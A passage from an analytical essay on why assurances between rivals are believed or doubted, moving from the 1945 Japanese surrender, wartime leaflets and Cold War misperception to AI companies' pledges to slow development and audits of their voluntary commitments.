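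The United States, Britain and China issued the final version, the Potsdam Declaration, on 26 July. It promised that soldiers could go home after disarming, that the Allies would not enslave the Japanese and that the occupation would end once the people had freely established a peaceful government. It also promised to punish war criminals and to remove those who had misled the country into conquest. The terms were generous to ordinary Japanese, but some of the leaders who had to accept them were likely to face trial.

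Japanese newspapers printed an edited text of the Potsdam Declaration that left out the passages saying that soldiers could return home and that the people would not be enslaved. Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki told reporters that his government would ignore the declaration. The government still hoped that the Soviet Union would mediate.

Between 6 and 9 August the United States dropped two atomic bombs and the Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria. Japan's six most senior leaders were still divided. Three wanted to surrender if the emperor kept his position. The other three also demanded that Japan disarm its own troops, try its own war criminals and face little or no occupation. The emperor sided with the first group. On 10 August Japan accepted the declaration on the understanding that it did not affect the emperor's "prerogatives" as sovereign ruler.

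Byrnes neither agreed nor refused. His reply made the emperor's authority "subject to" the Allied commander and left Japan's eventual form of government to "the freely expressed will of the Japanese people". The Japanese foreign ministry softened "subject to" in its translation, while the army chose a word closer to subjugation. For two days, each faction used the note to support its case.

American leaflets then helped to end the argument. On the night of 13 August, bombers scattered copies of Japan's secret offer and Byrnes's reply over Tokyo. Koichi Kido, the emperor's closest adviser, feared that soldiers who learned of the talks would revolt. He hurried to the emperor, who summoned his ministers the next morning and told them to accept. A group of officers occupied the palace grounds that night to prevent the surrender, but failed. The leaflets seem to have worked because leaders feared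 how the army would react, not because civilians read them and demanded peace.

Historians still disagree about whether an earlier promise about the emperor would have saved lives. Grew thought it would have, and Stimson later wrote that history might find that the United States had prolonged the war by its delay in stating its position. Togo's interest in the Atlantic Charter gives this view some support.

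Richard Frank, in *Downfall* (1999), argues against the idea that a promise to keep the imperial house would have brought surrender in July 1945. Japan's ambassador in Moscow suggested surrendering on that single condition that month, and Togo, the foreign minister, turned him down. On 9 August three leaders held out for more conditions, which also makes it hard to believe that one concession would have been enough in July. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), gives more weight to the Soviet attack than to the bombs. He doubts that a promise alone would have brought surrender while Tokyo hoped for Soviet help, but thinks it would have strengthened those who wanted peace.

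On this evidence, an earlier promise would probably not have ended the war in July. It might have shortened the deadlock in August, when the emperor's future was the one condition every faction agreed on. Some factions might also have read it as a sign that the Americans were tiring and would offer more if Japan held out.

### What soldiers believed about surrender

Surrender leaflets are the best-documented promises to an enemy's people, because the sender could later question some of the people who received them. Martin Herz, the chief leaflet writer at General Eisenhower's headquarters, described in *Some Psychological Lessons From Leaflet Propaganda in World War II* (1949) how his team tested its promises on prisoners.

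One early leaflet showed German prisoners in North America playing billiards, listening to the radio and living in a former hotel. Everything in it was true, but prisoners at Aversa in Italy refused to believe it, even though they said they would have surrendered sooner had they known how well the Allies would treat them. They laughed at the idea that prisoners got eggs for breakfast, and the team threw away the whole shipment of leaflets.

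Herz's writers then made the promise less attractive. Their new slogan was "It's no fun being a prisoner-of-war!", and the leaflets described captivity as grim but better than death. These leaflets worked much better. The most successful ordinary leaflet praised German soldiers' courage, blamed their defeat on Allied tanks and aircraft, and let the reader decide whether to surrender.

The team also revised its safe-conduct pass, which told Allied soldiers to treat the bearer well. Goucher College's *Insert 32* dates one version to between September 1944 and March 1945. After interviews with prisoners, the writers put the German text above the English and added a note that the two texts had the same meaning. They added Eisenhower's signature, then printed his name below it because Germans could not read the signature. They changed the colour from green to red so that soldiers could spot the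 pass on the ground. These changes made it clearer who was making the promise and what an American sentry would read.

It also helped that the Allies wanted to keep this promise, because stories of mistreated prisoners would have made other Germans fight harder, and Germany held Allied prisoners too. The soldier only had to get across the line alive, without overthrowing anyone or waiting for a treaty.

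German authorities tried to counter Allied promises to soldiers who surrendered. The Online Archive of California lists a German threat to punish soldiers found with the "red safe-conduct". After the Allies changed a leaflet to say that prisoners would stay in France instead of going to America, German propagandists claimed that the prisoners were going to Siberia. Herz's team chose not to deny the claim because a denial would spread it. Instead, the team put more stress on the Geneva Convention's guarantee that prisoners would go home soon after the war, and the rumour eventually stopped circulating.

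Promises that asked more of soldiers did worse. In the winter of 1941, Soviet leaflets called on German troops outside Moscow to save their country by overthrowing Hitler. Herz, who had talked to Austrian Communists involved in the campaign, thought the leaflets stiffened German morale because the soldiers had no way to do what they demanded.

Shils and Janowitz (1948), in *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II*, also drew on prisoner interviews. They thought a soldier's ties to the men in his company explained much about why he fought or surrendered and which appeals he answered. Men in intact units usually fought on, whatever they thought of the war, but were more open to a promise of safety once their unit had broken up. Prisoners who remembered Allied leaflets mostly recalled the promise of good treatment. Few recalled attacks on Nazi leaders, and most still expressed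 trust in Hitler well into the last winter of the war.

Later historians doubt that comradeship explains so much. According to Fritz, Omer Bartov found that many German soldiers, especially in Russia, had absorbed Nazi beliefs before they fought, and that those beliefs motivated them even in combat. A soldier who thought the enemy subhuman would be unlikely to trust its promises, however carefully worded.

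Prisoner interviews also leave out those who read a promise and kept fighting, who matter most for judging it. ARSOF History's *Cease Resistance* mentions hundreds of thousands of prisoners who said American battlefield propaganda had influenced them. Many had probably been surrounded or exhausted, and a prisoner has reason to tell his captors what they hope to hear. The interviews are better evidence of which leaflets were believable than of how many men surrendered because of them.

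### Modern attempts to win over foreign publics

Governments now spend billions of dollars a year on public diplomacy, which means addressing another country's people directly. Researchers have measured some of its effects by comparing people surveyed just before a foreign leader's visit with people surveyed just after. The data covered 86 visits by 15 leaders to 38 countries between 2008 and 2018, and included 32,456 people interviewed within five days of a visit.

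Approval of the visiting leader rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points, and disapproval fell by 1.4 points. The rise in approval lasted up to about 20 days. It was clear when news media covered the leader's public events and absent when the researchers found no such coverage, so censorship would presumably remove most of the effect. Leaders in their first year in office gained about twice as much as those who had served five years or more, perhaps because people knew less about the newer leaders.

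A government's actions can outweigh the effect of a visit abroad. In *Spinning the Globe*, Goldsmith and Horiuchi examined American visits after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The visits at first improved foreign opinion of American policy, but Good Authority's summary reports that the effect weakened once the Iraq war began, with some evidence of an eventual backlash.

A harder test took place in India in May 2020, when researchers showed internet users real tweets by Chinese diplomats. One group read about Chinese aid and friendship, another read attacks on the United States, and a third read about entertainment. In June, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought on the border, and at least 20 Indians died. The researchers repeated the experiment within days, bringing the total to 4,677 participants.

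The friendly messages improved opinions of China slightly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation on most measures. To the researchers' surprise, they had much the same effect after the killings as before. The attacks on the United States changed nothing in May, and in June they made participants think worse of the Chinese people. In a similar experiment, such posts lowered opinions of China in all three East Asian countries studied, most consistently in South Korea, according to AlphaGalileo's *Impact of China's "Wolf Warrior Diplomacy" on Public Opinion in East Asia*.

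These results are not evidence that foreign publics believe promises of restraint. People can approve of a visiting leader's performance and still expect his army to attack, and participants had nothing to lose by being too trusting. Some of the friendly posts in India described medical donations that China had already made, and none contained an assurance that Chinese soldiers would stay on their own side of the border. The studies also measured only opinion. They don't show that warmer feelings led any government to arm less, and a government that controls the press or jails protesters can ignore such feelings for a long time.

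## Why true assurances are doubted and false ones believed

The receiver in the earlier models correctly judges how much a pledge should change its mind, but real receivers often don't. Some explain away good evidence, as Soviet officers did when the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. Others accept promises that a liar could have made just as easily.

### Old images and new evidence

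The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that officials fit new evidence to the image they already have of another state. He thought this was sometimes reasonable, because evidence about intentions is usually ambiguous and someone who dropped a well-supported belief at every odd report would struggle to understand anything. Officials go wrong when they overlook that the evidence also fits a different image and count it as further support for their own.

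Suppose a receiver thinks its rival is 80% likely to be aggressive, then sees it withdraw troops. If an aggressive government would be only a quarter as likely to do this as a restrained one, the receiver's estimate should drop to 50%. But if the receiver believes an aggressor would be nine tenths as likely to withdraw, perhaps to lull its victims, its estimate drops only to 78%. If it sees the withdrawal as a trick that aggressors favour, and so twice as likely from them, its estimate rises to 89%.

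The classic example is Ole Holsti's research in the 1960s on John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Holsti coded Dulles's statements about the Soviet Union in more than 400 public documents for how hostile he thought Soviet policy was, how strong and successful he thought the country was, and whether he thought it was good or bad. When Dulles saw Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to see the country as weaker or failing, but his view of its character hardly changed. He took friendly behaviour as a symptom of weakness, so it gave him no reason to expect friendliness once the weakness passed.

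In May 1956 Moscow announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters that he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs. His concern was reasonable, because the Soviet economy was short of workers and nuclear weapons were replacing soldiers. But given how he saw the Soviet Union, he would have taken a larger army as a sign of hostility, and he took a smaller one as a sign of cunning or exhaustion, so no decision about the army could have reassured him.

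One weakness of Holsti's evidence is that Dulles was speaking in public while trying to hold an alliance together and persuade allies to rearm. Admitting that the Soviet threat had shrunk would not have helped. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* makes the more general point that governments may promote distrust of a foreign enemy to legitimise their own rule or policies. A leader who rejects an assurance in public may privately believe it.

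### Who is persuaded by a costly signal

A survey avoids part of this problem, because its participants have no alliance to manage. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The agreement was a good test of a costly signal, since it required Iran to remove about two thirds of its installed centrifuges and ship nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. People who had needed the least reassurance were the most likely to revise their beliefs about Iran, so costly signals widened the differences in Americans' beliefs.

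Kertzer and colleagues attribute this polarisation to motivated scepticism, the habit of accepting evidence that suits one's general outlook and picking holes in evidence that doesn't. Polarisation alone doesn't establish that bias. If one person starts out 50% sure that Iran is an aggressor and another 90% sure, and both correctly judge that an aggressor would be a quarter as likely as a non-aggressor to act as Iran did, they should end at 20% and about 69%. The gap between them widens from 40 points to 49 although neither is biased. Bias is harder to rule out when a hawk barely changes his mind, unless he has a reason to think that an aggressive Iran would have signed the same deal. Some critics of the agreement thought they had such a reason, because several of its limits were due to expire after 10 or 15 years and a patient government could wait.

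Whichever explanation is right, the officials a sender most needs to convince will be the hardest to convince. A gesture that reassures the rival's doves may not change the hawks' minds, and if the hawks control the defence ministry, the rival will keep arming.

Most people may also need stronger evidence to believe that another state is friendly than to believe that it is hostile. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public in which another state either mobilised or withdrew part of its army. Participants saw the mobilisation of even a small part as a credible sign of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of a large part as conciliatory.

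Some caution is sensible, since troops can return and trusting an aggressor is worse than hedging against a friend. But the 20% threshold in the running example already allows for this. If the receiver also raises its estimate of the risk to be safe, it counts the same danger twice and will reject assurances it would be better off accepting.

### An offer from the wrong side

In the 1980s Constance Stillinger and fellow researchers stopped pedestrians in the United States and asked what they thought of a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers. Everyone heard the same plan, but the researchers varied who had supposedly proposed it:

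| Supposed author | Share who thought the plan was even-handed or favoured the United States |
|---|---|
| President Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

People think less of a proposal because an opponent made it, an effect psychologists call reactive devaluation. Lee Ross, who identified the effect with Stillinger, wrote the chapter that became the standard reference, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995). Later research in Israel found that Jewish Israelis liked a real peace plan written by their own government less when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians.

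The pedestrians' reaction was partly reasonable. Few of them could have worked out how the cuts would affect the balance of forces, so it was useful to know who had proposed them. Gorbachev was unlikely to propose something that would harm the Soviet Union. Their mistake was to infer that cuts that were good for the Soviet Union must be bad for the United States. That follows when two sides are dividing a fixed sum, but nuclear arms cuts can make both sides safer, and in 1991 they saved both governments money.

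A real proposal from the same period shows how hard it could be to tell what a Soviet offer meant. On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev announced a plan to abolish nuclear weapons in three stages by the year 2000, starting with a 50% cut in long-range weapons. Some American officials took it for propaganda. According to the National Security Archive, two senior figures, Akhromeyev and Kornienko, had drafted the plan, while Gorbachev saw it as a chance to restart stalled talks and thought it would appeal to Reagan, who also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. His aide Andrei Grachev said that by adopting it Gorbachev also "trapped" his own military into supporting deep cuts. The drafters seem to have expected a refusal. If so, they did mean the plan as propaganda, as the American sceptics thought, even though Gorbachev meant it seriously.

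A sender can't easily keep its name off a pledge, but it can let someone else propose the idea first, as Tong Zhao suggested for the ban on satellite tests.

### "The last territorial claim"

Some receivers believe false assurances. In a speech in Berlin on 26 September 1938, Hitler said that the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, was his last territorial claim in Europe and that he wanted no Czechs. He gave up nothing by making this promise. The crowd was cheering his threats against the Czech government, and Britain and France were more likely to hand over the region if they thought he would stop there.

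The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had already heard this in private and largely believed it. After first meeting Hitler that month, he wrote to his sister that Hitler could be relied on once he had given his word. He told his cabinet that Hitler would not deliberately deceive someone he respected. But in a British poll that autumn, more than eight in ten people said they did not believe that Hitler had no more territorial ambitions.

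There was plenty of evidence that Hitler's assurances were unreliable. He had written in *Mein Kampf* that Germany should conquer land in the east. In March 1936, as his troops entered the Rhineland, he announced that Germany had no territorial demands in Europe. That July he recognised Austria's sovereignty, and less than two years later he annexed the country. During the annexation, Hermann Göring gave the Czechoslovak envoy his word of honour that Czechoslovakia had nothing to fear.

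Chamberlain could explain most of Hitler's earlier actions more charitably, by assuming that Hitler wanted to unite Germans and would then be satisfied. The Rhineland, Austria and the Sudetenland were all largely German. That explanation failed in March 1939, when German troops occupied Prague, and by the end of the month Britain had promised to defend Poland. Hitler therefore did face a penalty for breaking the pledge, but it was too small to stop him.

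The effect of Hitler's promise itself is harder to judge. Chamberlain's military advisers had told him that Britain was not ready to fight, and he went on rearming after the Munich agreement gave Hitler the Sudetenland, so he might have signed it without believing Hitler. A leader who badly wants to avoid a war also has a motive to find his opponent sincere, and Chamberlain's letters suggest that he did believe Hitler.

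### Missiles that were not in Cuba

In September 1962 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, assured Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, that Moscow would put no offensive weapons in Cuba. A week later the news agency TASS said that the arms going there were purely defensive. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told President Kennedy much the same on 18 October, two days after Kennedy learned of the missile sites from aerial photographs.

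These denials required no sacrifice and were useful until the missiles were ready. Dobrynin could deliver his without guilt because his own government hadn't told him the truth, so anyone who studied his face for signs of lying would have found none.

American intelligence agencies reached the conclusion Moscow wanted, but they relied on more than its word. In their estimate of 19 September, they judged that the Soviet Union could gain militarily from placing ballistic missiles in Cuba but probably wouldn't place them there, since it had never been known to station them outside its own territory and the risk seemed out of character. John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed. He asked why the Soviets were installing expensive anti-aircraft missiles around the island unless they had something there to protect. Refugees were reporting long missiles on trucks, though many earlier such reports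 had been wrong.

A U-2 spy plane showed on 14 October that the Soviet assurance was false. It might have done so sooner if officials had not restricted flights over western Cuba for fear of losing an aircraft. Unlike Hitler's promise, the Soviet assurance concerned something that already existed and could be photographed. Kennedy escaped the worst consequences of the false assurance because his government kept checking, though somewhat late.

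### Russia's denials in 2022

In the winter of 2021–22, Russian officials repeatedly denied that they planned to invade Ukraine. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov did so after talks with American diplomats in Geneva in January. On 15 February the defence ministry announced that some units were returning to base after exercises and released film of tanks on trains, but Russia invaded nine days later.

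An army that sends a few units away but keeps most of its force at the border loses little and can bring the units back, even though the move looks like a sacrifice that shows good faith. Russia's claimed withdrawal could also be checked. American officials said the next day that Russia had in fact added as many as 7,000 troops. Commercial satellites had been photographing the build-up for months, and there were reports that the army had moved blood supplies for the wounded close to the front. The American and British governments also, unusually, published their intelligence.

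Many governments still doubted that a full invasion was coming. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later explained that French intelligence had judged, correctly, that conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost, and had thought Russia had other options. Others distrusted the accurate American warning more than Russia's denial because they remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. President Volodymyr Zelensky also played down the danger publicly, but he later said he had wanted to prevent panic and economic collapse, so his statements are poor evidence of what he believed.

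The French analysts in 2022 made almost the same error as the American ones in 1962. Both judged that a sensible government would not take the action being denied, so the official denials agreed with what they already believed. Chamberlain's theory of German nationalism played a similar role. In all three cases, the assurance only had to fit a comfortable belief, so it could succeed without being convincing on its own.

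The senders often revealed more about their aims to other audiences than to their rivals. Hitler set out his aims in *Mein Kampf* for German readers. In July 2021 Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people and that modern Ukraine stood on historically Russian land. The essay was non-binding too, but he had less reason to mislead his own supporters about his aims than to mislead Washington.

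### What officials look at instead

If words are easy to fake, a careful government should look for acts by its rival that an aggressor would avoid. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo examined whether governments do this. She used archives and interviews to trace how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union.

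She found that leaders and intelligence services attend to different things, and that neither follows the signalling models closely. Leaders rely heavily on vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting the other side, and they accept or reject other evidence according to what they already believe. Intelligence services mostly count weapons and study military plans, because that is what they are organised to do.

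A meeting may give a leader real information, but the confidence it produces doesn't show whether that information is good. Reagan came to trust Gorbachev partly through their summits, and this served him well, whereas Chamberlain's personal impression of Hitler misled him. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same Soviet concessions but did not change his mind. The CIA director, William Burns, went to Moscow in November 2021 to warn against an invasion of Ukraine and came home more worried.

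Counting weapons has the opposite weakness. Britain would have recognized the threat from Germany this way, but a frightened state can buy the same tanks as a greedy one, so the count alone can't distinguish them. An analyst who relies on it will also be slow to notice that leaders have changed their minds, since their armies shrink much later.

### What a government does at home

Recent research suggests that how a government treats its own people is another kind of evidence. In Kydd's model, fear of exploitation makes a first concession hard when trust is low. A domestic reform can avoid this risk because most of what the government gains or loses from it doesn't depend on the rival.

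The researchers add a number, β, for the share of the payoff that is independent of what the rival does. In their main example, a restrained government gets 1 from acting as it wishes and −0.1 from acting against its own preferences, and loses 0.9 if it cooperates and the rival exploits it. If it is certain that the rival will do its worst, its payoffs are:

- from cooperating: β × 1 − (1 − β) × 0.9
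- from refusing: β × (−0.1)

The government does better by cooperating than by refusing when β is above 0.45. For an arms cut, β is perhaps 0.2, so cooperating would yield −0.52 and refusing −0.02, and the government keeps its arms. For a press reform with β at 0.7, cooperating yields 0.43 and refusing −0.07, so the government goes ahead however suspicious it is. It can also make the reform very large, so it doesn't need to find Kydd's narrow range of stakes.

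A rival learns something from a government's liberal reforms only if governments that want such reforms are also less likely to be aggressive. That link varies from case to case, and illiberal policies can be reassuring too. American officials, for example, warmed to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, when he cracked down on Communists in 1958.

Gorbachev is the researchers' main example. Washington dismissed his halt to nuclear tests but took notice when he freed the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986, and when he let far more Soviet Jews emigrate. George Shultz, the secretary of state, later wrote that Sakharov's release had impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. A senior CIA analyst recalled that sceptics could still predict a return to the old system until the political reforms of 1988, after which nobody could say Gorbachev was just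 talking.

But Gorbachev was making foreign concessions in the same years, including a December 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, with inspections to verify this. Memoirs can't reliably separate the two influences. The researchers also chose the case partly because earlier theories explained it poorly, so it illustrates their argument better than it tests it. Judging Hitler by his domestic conduct would have led to the right conclusion, since by 1938 he had abolished rival parties and stripped German Jews of citizenship. But domestic conduct is an imprecise guide, because many governments that persecute their own citizens never attack a neighbour.

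### The promises nobody remembers

Three famous lies are poor evidence that assurances are usually false, because they became famous for being lies. Suppose governments made 1,000 assurances and broke 100, and historians wrote about 60 of the broken ones but only 9 of the 900 that were kept. A reader of those histories would find that 60 of 69 assurances, or 87%, had been broken, when the true figure was 10%.

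Other errors make pledges look more reliable than they were. A secret breach counts as a kept promise until someone discovers it, as the Soviet Union's breach of the ban on biological weapons did for years, and so does a pledge that the sender never had a reason to break. When a receiver rejects an assurance and attacks, nobody finds out whether the sender would have kept it, so cases of excessive doubt are especially hard to identify. Hindsight also distorts how we judge these cases. McCone's reasoning about the anti-aircraft missiles looks obvious now, but the Soviet Union had sent the same missiles to other countries where they were not protecting ballistic missiles.

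Calculating how often pledges are honest would require a list of pledges chosen without regard to how they turned out, and research on alliances shows how much the result depends on how the list is made. In 1980 Alan Sabrosky found that states fought alongside their allies 27% of the time when war came. Twenty years later Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues checked what each treaty actually required, since many did not apply to the war in question, and found that states had kept their promises about 75% of the time. Those treaties were between friends, and there seems to be no comparable count for unilateral pledges to rivals. The vague wording of many such pledges would make one difficult to produce.

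## Pledges by AI developers to their rivals and the public

Researchers have checked every signatory to some of the promises made by AI companies, which nobody seems to have done for unilateral pledges between states. They faced the same difficulty a rival would, because most of what they wanted to know happens inside the companies.

AI companies make most of their public pledges to customers, employees and governments. A few pledges concern the race between developers, and a competitor might rely on those when deciding how fast to develop its own AI.

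### Promises instead of contracts

Competitors that wanted to slow down together could sign a contract, but it might break American competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Good motives are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition between its members would endanger the public.

A company can announce its own restraint and hope that others follow, because acting alone involves no agreement with competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down but admitted that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". An offer to slow down if a competitor does the same is riskier than an unconditional promise because it can look like an invitation to collude. That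 may be one reason companies address such offers to the public and leave out dates and amounts.

Promises are also quicker to make than contracts. On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic's systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise on social media that day. Anthropic then took about a month to settle terms with its main evaluator, and OpenAI took two months to sign agreements with its own. A contract between the two companies to limit each other's training would probably have taken longer still, because they would have had to disclose the size and planned start dates of their training runs to each other, and both treat this information as a trade secret.

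Rivals can see what a company releases, whom it hires and which test results it publishes. They can also see it building data centres, but not what it trains in them. They can tell from a new release that the company hasn't stopped, but they learn very little from a gap between releases, because a failed training run looks the same from outside as a voluntary pause.

The company usually reviews test results before they are published. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up. Even an uncensored evaluation has limits. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another non-profit, explained that it is very hard to learn much from test results about situations other than the ones tested.

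### Google's promise about weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

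This promise had no stated conditions or end date, but Google removed it in February 2025. Two of its executives explained the removal by citing a global competition for leadership in AI and saying that democracies should lead. So the promise turned out to depend on what rivals did.

The employees who had forced Google to make the promise were also the most likely to punish the company for breaking it. They could see some of its work from inside, and Google would have struggled to replace thousands of them. Some complained when Google withdrew the promise in 2025, but employees did not revolt as they had in 2018, and Google did not restore the promise. While the promise stood, a rival would have found it hard to detect secret work on weapons, but it could easily see the withdrawal because Google announced it. Google could end the promise just by editing a web page, and this counted as a change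 of policy rather than a breach.

### Offers to slow down if others do

In its Charter, also from 2018, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. It suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI's charter promises that it will stop competing with, and start assisting, a value-aligned and safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI decides whether a competitor is value-aligned and how close it is. An aggressive company could have made this promise as easily as a restrained one, since it could always decide that no competitor qualified. A competitor couldn't easily prove a breach, because the dispute would be about OpenAI's judgment rather than an observable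 act. OpenAI has continued to compete with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded partly out of concern about safety.

Other leaders have made looser offers. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. After Amodei's September essay, Hassabis, Altman and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support, according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to deploy what they develop, as Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding deployment is a much smaller concession than slowing research, because a company could still use the undeployed model to build its successor.

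AI developers who promise to slow down if their rivals do could all be sincere and still never slow down. Suppose two companies make this promise while racing each other. They would keep their word if both slowed down, but also if both kept racing, because neither would have seen the other slow down.

Pledges are less likely to reassure rivals when more companies are involved. Suppose there are five, and each will slow down only if it is at least 80% sure that all four of the others will. If each of the others is 90% likely to slow down, independently, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. So nobody slows down, even though everyone wants to and thinks the others are probably honest. Each company would have to be about 95% likely to slow down to meet the 80% threshold. If even one of the four is only 50% likely, perhaps because it is in another country and has promised nothing,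 the chance that all four do can't exceed 50%, however reliable the other three are.

Companies could improve such an offer by specifying which competitors it covers, what each would have to do, and a date. But an offer that precise looks much more like an agreement between competitors, which brings back the legal problem.

Some companies have also set conditions that let them weaken their pledges. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in its safety policy that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. If several companies have a clause like this, one careless competitor can free all of them from their promises.

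### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that, whatever its rivals did, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it couldn't meet the safety standards those models required. Under a footnote in the 2024 version, Anthropic could lower those standards if another developer went ahead without equivalent protections.

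Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

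Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME that the change showed methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models' capabilities. He also worried that without a clear line, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm. A further objection is that Anthropic always knew competitors might be racing when the time came to pause. It gave that competition as its reason for dropping the promise, but the promise would have meant most in that situation.

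Anthropic's argument may still be right about safety. If one of five companies pauses and the other four don't notice or care, less careful developers will build the technology almost as soon. But that is a reason not to promise a unilateral pause in the first place, and Anthropic had used its promise to recruit staff and win goodwill for more than two years.

The change matters less to a competitor than to the public. A competitor mainly wants to know what Anthropic will do if it gets far ahead, and the new policy still envisages restraint in that case. However, Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant, a competitor can't see inside the company to check, and no one can test the promise until Anthropic is ahead.

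As far as is publicly known, no customer or court penalised Anthropic for the change, though employees and job applicants could have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. The same pressure ought to work against Anthropic if it abandons a practice its recruits valued, though recruits can react only to what they know about. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which gives competitors a false idea of how much it matters.

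### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic once held back a model without having promised to. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and other publicly available models had narrowed.

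The delay was probably expensive, since ChatGPT became the best-known AI product in the world during those months. An aggressive company would have been less willing to let a competitor release first, so the delay is better evidence of restraint than a promise would have been. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the release of language models as one of its case studies of costly signals.

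But competitors mostly heard about Anthropic's delay after it was over, so it could not have reassured them while they were deciding how fast to move. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during it. Anthropic was also a small company in 2022, with little experience of running a consumer product, and might have waited anyway. A delay can reassure competitors only if they learn of it in time and have some reason to believe it was voluntary.

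### Checking the promises of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on testing, security and openness, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every question. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

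| Company | Share of the 30 questions answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

A "no" meant only that the company hadn't published enough evidence that it had kept a commitment. The company may have kept it without saying so, and it hadn't promised to publish proof for most of its commitments. So OpenAI may have scored higher than Apple because it did more, published more, or both.

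Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief could copy, and eleven scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the individual scores they report. They accept that describing security in too much detail could weaken it. A competitor may fear that a hostile government will steal a careless company's model, but for this reason it can't expect that company to publish its defences.

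Some high scores were just as hard to interpret. The average for labelling AI-made images and sound was 92%, largely because companies that made no images or sound got full marks. The commitments were also so vague that the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. They gave Meta a point for protecting children because it worked with two charities, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They also could not tell whether a company had changed anything because of its commitments, so they want companies to report what they did within six months of signing.

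Sixteen companies made stronger commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and others joined later. They promised to publish safety policies and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below a set level. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve policies that companies had published by late 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any of the companies specified what a model would have to be able to do before they stopped developing it. For the rest, neither a competitor nor the public could tell when a company had reached the point at which it had promised to stop.

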